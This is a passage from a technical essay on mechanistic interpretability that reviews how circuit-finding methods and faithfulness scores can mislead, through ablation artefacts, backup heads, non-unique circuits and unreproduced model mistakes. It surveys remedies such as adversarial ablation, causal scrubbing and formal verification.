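The researcher then ran the search on an invented task that the model has no reason to be able to do. The next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the search finds real behaviour more easily than invented behaviour. But a small circuit with a low task loss is not proof that the model already had the mechanism.

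Circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but the circuit left out the nodes that compute this pattern, so its head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were large at names and close to zero elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would learn that the head moves information about the name, but not that the model uses attention to pick out the name.

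Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node in an IOI circuit tracked the gender of the first name and lowered the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation at the last token didn't depend on the first name. A node in a punctuation circuit separated questions from statements only after pruning. Another node responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model.

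The most direct evidence comes from new prompts. In the simplified IOI task, the model must continue a prompt like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The search used only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The larger model, with a residual stream of 3,072 numbers, gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on the original prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts.

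The researcher ran the search on this model 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they followed the wrong rule. Which rule a circuit followed depended on the random start, although the model was the same each time.

### Layer normalisation and the limits of the replication

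Layer normalisation could cause part of the problem, because it can amplify the few nodes left after pruning. When the researcher froze its divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger at the same loss.

Freezing the divisors helped the larger model's circuits generalise to same-gender prompts but made generalisation worse in a smaller model. The researcher tuned the search settings once for each model and task, so the 100 runs were not fully independent, and a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. Freezing is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

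These results come from small models and zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The researcher switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later concluded that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues' published circuits may therefore be better than these. The replication is evidence against the pruning method but not against training with sparse weights. That training might still produce simpler mechanisms that a better search could find.

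It is hard to check whether a circuit contains the model's most important nodes. The researcher ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, and every circuit examined lacked many of the top 20. But the missing nodes were often active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only keep later activations in their normal range, as *z* does in the example above, and it is debatable whether an explanation of pronouns should include them.

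### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If ablation changes what units compute, a faithfulness score could also rank circuits in the wrong order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fourteen tasks. For four of them, researchers had found circuits by hand in ordinary pretrained transformers. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built around known mechanisms.

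To study the score separately from the search, they made variants of each known circuit:

1. Remove between one unit and 75% of the circuit's units, and add the same number from outside it.
2. Repeat this with 30 random seeds for each number of changes.
3. Score every variant by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts.
4. On 100 other prompts, measure how often the variant gives the same answer as the full model. (On Greater-Than, they measured how often its answer was correct.)
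5. Count a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better KL score did worse in step 4.

Step 4 always replaced ablated values with values from other prompts, while step 3 used either values from other prompts, means, or zeros. When both steps used values from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of variants on the four pretrained-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. When step 3 used zeros instead, the misranking rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%.

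Geng and colleagues then repeated the comparison on circuits from four search methods, each run with 30 seeds per task. Edge-SP is a method that learns a mask over edges. The table shows how often the score misranked two circuits from the same method on the four pretrained-model tasks:

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
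| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The score can therefore be little better than chance at choosing between two circuits from one method. But the choice often matters little. In the first column, when the score misranked a pair, the higher-ranked circuit matched the model on only 1 to 2 percentage points fewer answers than the other, on average. With zeros, the average difference was 1 to 4 points for three of the methods and 12 for Edge-SP.

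Results on InterpBench, where the mechanisms are known, are similar. With values from other prompts, the score sometimes ranked a variant above the true circuit, but those variants were never more than 0.34 points worse on average. With zeros, the differences were much larger. On one task, the score ranked the variant above the true circuit in 72% of comparisons, and these variants were 61 points worse on average.

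Some of these failures come from how misranking is defined. KL divergence and agreement on the top answer measure different things, as the circuits for "The parents" showed earlier, so they can disagree even when ablation causes no distortion. Step 4 also always uses values from other prompts, so a score based on zeros could correctly rank circuits by their behaviour under zero ablation and still count as wrong. But a different score would not remove the problem, because logit and probability differences misranked pairs at similar rates, and in thousands of comparisons all three scores preferred the same worse circuit.

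To test whether ablation itself caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection led the score to rank the better circuit higher, and the corrected ranking held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the connections into a single component.

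This is good evidence that a few altered inputs can decide a comparison, although 50 attempts give each pair many chances to change order. It doesn't provide a better faithfulness score, because the restored values may supply information that the circuit could not compute. Geng and colleagues also stress that their measure in step 4 covers only behaviour. A circuit could match all of the model's answers and still use a different mechanism.

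### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model should give the same wrong answers as the model, not only the same right ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, separated the two. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so an average over all prompts hardly reflects its mistakes. With mean ablation, they found:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (logit difference) | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
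|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Because there are only two names to choose from, the hand-found circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. The circuit explains how GPT-2 can solve the task but leaves out most of what makes the model fail. The automated searches were designed to match the model's output probabilities, including its mistakes, rather than to reward right answers.

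The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search examples wrong on difficult science questions, but a circuit with 1% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Giving mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

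Small margins are another reason circuits match fewer of a model's wrong answers than its right ones. When a model makes a mistake, its top answers often have nearly equal scores, so a small error in the circuit can change which one it picks. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, the gap disappeared in some cases. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 46.7% of the right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones in this comparison on science questions. On IOI the gap remained for every circuit in the table, so those circuits must be missing something.

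Zhang and colleagues searched for the missing parts of the hand-found circuit, looking for heads at particular token positions that would reproduce the model's mistakes while preserving its right answers. They selected 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure brought agreement on mistakes to between 17% and 41%. Raising the repeated name's score by a fixed amount brought it to 20%, so the gain doesn't come from making the circuit wrong more often.

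Some of the added heads carried information about the sentence's object. For example, Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read from "bone" in "gave a bone to" with what they would have read from "snack". Substitutions like this one corrected the circuit's answer on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The object influenced heads already in the circuit, which then copied the wrong name.

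This result applies to one circuit on one task, and the additions greatly enlarge a circuit that was appealing because it was small. Comparing a circuit's mistakes with the model's also requires a task on which the model makes enough mistakes. Zhang and colleagues left out some standard tasks because the models got almost everything right. When there are enough mistakes to compare, the check is easy to run and needs no new interventions.

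### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even a circuit that matches the model on every possible input may have rivals. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The model has six units:

*v*₁ = *x*₂

*v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁

*v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂

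*v*₆ = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂ = 0

The output combines all six by XOR. Equal pairs cancel, so it always equals *x*₂. With zero ablation, *v*₁ alone reproduces the output, and so do *v*₂ and *v*₄ together, since *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they describe different algorithms. In the first, the model reads *x*₂ directly, while in the second it computes a combination of the inputs and then removes *x*₁.

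The removal test can't separate them either. Ablating *v*₁ leaves an output of 0 on every input, and so does ablating *v*₂ and *v*₄.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this non-identifiability in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network trained on XOR, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and larger networks had more such circuits. They also give an example with a network trained on handwritten digits.

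*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* extends this work to other small networks and Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Sparse weights may therefore not solve the problem, although these networks are far simpler than a transformer.

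Méloux and colleagues discuss how the importance of non-uniqueness depends on the purpose of the explanation. Any circuit that reliably predicts or controls a model is enough for someone who only wants to do that, but finding out which algorithm the model runs requires evidence that distinguishes between the candidates. More precise faithfulness scores on the same ablation won't provide that evidence. Nobody knows how often genuinely different algorithms fit the same behavior in a language model, because enumerating its circuits is impossible.

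### Finding backups

Removal tests catch units that matter only after pruning, such as *u* in the first example, but backups can mislead them. Suppose a backup *b* switches on only when the main unit *a* is off:

*b* = 1 − *a*, and *y* = *a* + *b*

In the full model, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Setting *a* to 0 turns on *b*, so *y* stays at 1 and *a* appears unimportant. If a researcher holds *b* at its original value of 0 during the ablation, *y* falls to 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a unit held fixed in this way a witness.

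In GPT-2's IOI circuit, corrupting all the main name-copying heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.14, while corrupting their backups lowered it by 0.74. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over different choices of witnesses, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

Researchers rarely know in advance which units are backups, so JuntaLearner searches over sets:

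1. Give every attention head a trainable score.
2. Draw sets of heads, favouring those with high scores.
3. Corrupt each set on the same prompts, with or without some later heads as witnesses.
4. Raise the scores of heads in the sets that did the most damage.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets.

Large sets reveal effects that appear only when a unit and its backup are disabled together, and smaller sets help to distinguish individual units. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from removing each method's top heads on five tasks in three models. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65, exact ablation of one head at a time averaged 0.64, and EAP-IG averaged 0.51, where 1 means as much damage as corrupting every head.

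JuntaLearner's gain over exact ablation is therefore small with one configuration per model, and it rises only to 0.03 (0.67 versus 0.64) when the settings are chosen separately for each task. Its main practical advantage is speed in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact ablation took 97. In the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact ablation. Witnesses also helped less than the IOI example suggests. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it made circuits more specific to their tasks but less faithful and less damaging to remove.

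### Separating AND from OR

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains missing backups by how a later unit combines its inputs. The unit may need all of them (AND), need only one (OR), or add up their effects (ADDER). The earlier two-unit saturation example, *y* = min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), behaves like an OR gate.

Most searches start from a clean run and corrupt one unit at a time. The reverse is to start from a corrupted run and restore one unit at a time. The two directions reveal different gates:

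| Gate with two inputs | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | large change | no change |
| OR | no change | large change |
| ADDER | partial change | partial change |

Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. An edge that only the first search finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only the second finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. They keep the two resulting circuits the same size because, if one were much larger, many ADDER edges would be misclassified as AND or OR edges.

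They added this procedure to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning in GPT-2 small. On three tasks, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. In IOI, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads are backups for each other, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

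Faithfulness was about the same as before, so comparing faithfulness alone would not have shown the improvement. The extra computation is modest, roughly that of a second search. But real activations vary continuously, and the three gates don't include inhibition, such as *b* = 1 − *a* in the backup example.

The distinction could be useful for SAE features, whose thresholds can act as gates. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.0 and two earlier features feed into it. If each supplies 0.7, both are needed to activate it, as in an AND gate, but if each supplies 1.2, either is enough, as in an OR gate. Chen and colleagues mention SAEs only as future work.

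### Changing what the test ablates

Ablating everything outside a circuit at once lets errors cancel. In the earlier example of five units that contribute 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −1, a circuit without the units contributing 1 and −1 had a perfect score. Ablating only one of those two units changes the target from 4 to 3 or 5, which reveals the omission.

A commenter on the replication post who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, recommended testing a circuit by keeping it intact and ablating subsets of the other units. The subsets can be chosen at random or by an optimiser that searches for the most damaging one. The optimiser needs limits, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on individual inputs. One solution is to make it use the same ablation for a whole batch of inputs.

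In the XOR example, this test rejects both small circuits. Ablating *v*₂ alone changes the model's output from *x*₂ to *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, so *v*₂ has to be in the circuit even though *v*₃ normally cancels it. Only circuits that contain *v*₁ to *v*₅ pass. The test thus removes the ambiguity, but the resulting circuit is larger and harder to read.

The test is difficult to pass in a real model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a language model's weights into parts and uses an optimiser to ablate only those the decomposition treats as unimportant for the current input. The model's behaviour was fairly robust to about 20 optimisation steps but not to 160. It is unclear how many steps a good explanation should survive, and no compact explanation may be able to survive an unlimited search.

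Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests claims about what each node represents. Suppose a researcher claims that a node carries the gender of the first name and nothing else that matters. The method replaces the node's value with its value on another prompt whose first name has the same gender, and replaces the values of nodes the researcher considers irrelevant with their values on random prompts. If the researcher's explanation is right, the model's average performance should hardly change.

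Causal scrubbing could expose the nodes that changed roles in the weight-sparse circuits, because a value from a prompt with the same gender won't help if the node doesn't normally encode gender. But it requires a detailed hypothesis, and a pruning algorithm only provides a list of units. The replication's author considers the method promising but possibly too strict, since small omissions can add up across many replacements.

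### Circuits with provable guarantees

All of these tests use a limited number of inputs and ablations. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a small region around each test image. They join a copy of the circuit to the full model and run a neural network verifier on the result, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs. A similar proof covers every set of ablation values that inputs from such a region can produce.

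They tested image networks, with neurons as units for handwritten digits and whole filters for the other datasets. The table compares a search that checks individual inputs with one that proves agreement over the region:

| Dataset | Sampled search: circuits that hold over the region | Circuit size, sampled and proved | Time per circuit, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
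| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold over the region by construction, and they are only slightly larger. However, computing each one takes three to 50 minutes even in these small networks, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

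Hadad and colleagues also study what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. In the XOR example, *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ together are faithful, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. A search that removes one unit at a time would stop there, although *v*₁ alone is faithful. They prove that such a search can't stop at a circuit that contains a smaller faithful one if adding units never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also prove that sufficiently broad guarantees on inputs and ablation values ensure that this condition holds.

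Proving that a circuit agrees with the model does not establish which mechanism the model uses. Under zero ablation, the two small XOR circuits both match the model exactly on all four possible inputs, so a proof limited to that ablation would hold for both.

### Tests on SAE features and internal targets

Researchers have tried few of these remedies on the circuits for which they might matter most. The table sets each one beside the failure it addresses:

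| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal score | units that matter only after pruning | backups can hide a unit's effect | heads, neurons, SAE features, an internal coordinate |
| Agreement on mistakes | circuits that do the task better than the model | needs enough mistakes | heads and edges |
| JuntaLearner | backups | training, slow in small models | heads, MLPs |
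| Corrupting and restoring | missing OR or AND inputs | roughly a second search | edges |
| Random or adversarial ablation | omitted effects that cancel | repeated runs, larger circuits | parts of weight matrices |
| Causal scrubbing | units with the wrong role in the explanation | a detailed hypothesis | components of small transformers |
| Verification | failures between the tested inputs | minutes to hours per circuit | neurons and filters of small image networks |

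Only removal scores have been used on both SAE features and internal targets. Caples and colleagues removed random subsets of SAE features, which is close to random ablation, but they chose those subsets from inside the circuit. Cluster resampling replaces the values of ablated SAE features with values from similar contexts. This resembles causal scrubbing but doesn't test a claim about what each feature represents. For internal targets, restoring the refusal coordinate tested whether the selected edges worked through that coordinate, but not whether they produce it on an ordinary prompt.

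Most of the other tests would carry over with small changes. An optimiser could search outside the circuit for SAE features whose ablation changes the target feature, with the error terms held fixed or ablated separately. Agreement on mistakes needs a new definition, because an activation has no right answer. If a feature normally detects plural nouns, researchers could collect the singular nouns that also activate it and check whether the circuit responds to the same ones. A circuit that responds only to the plurals would be more selective than the feature it is meant to explain.
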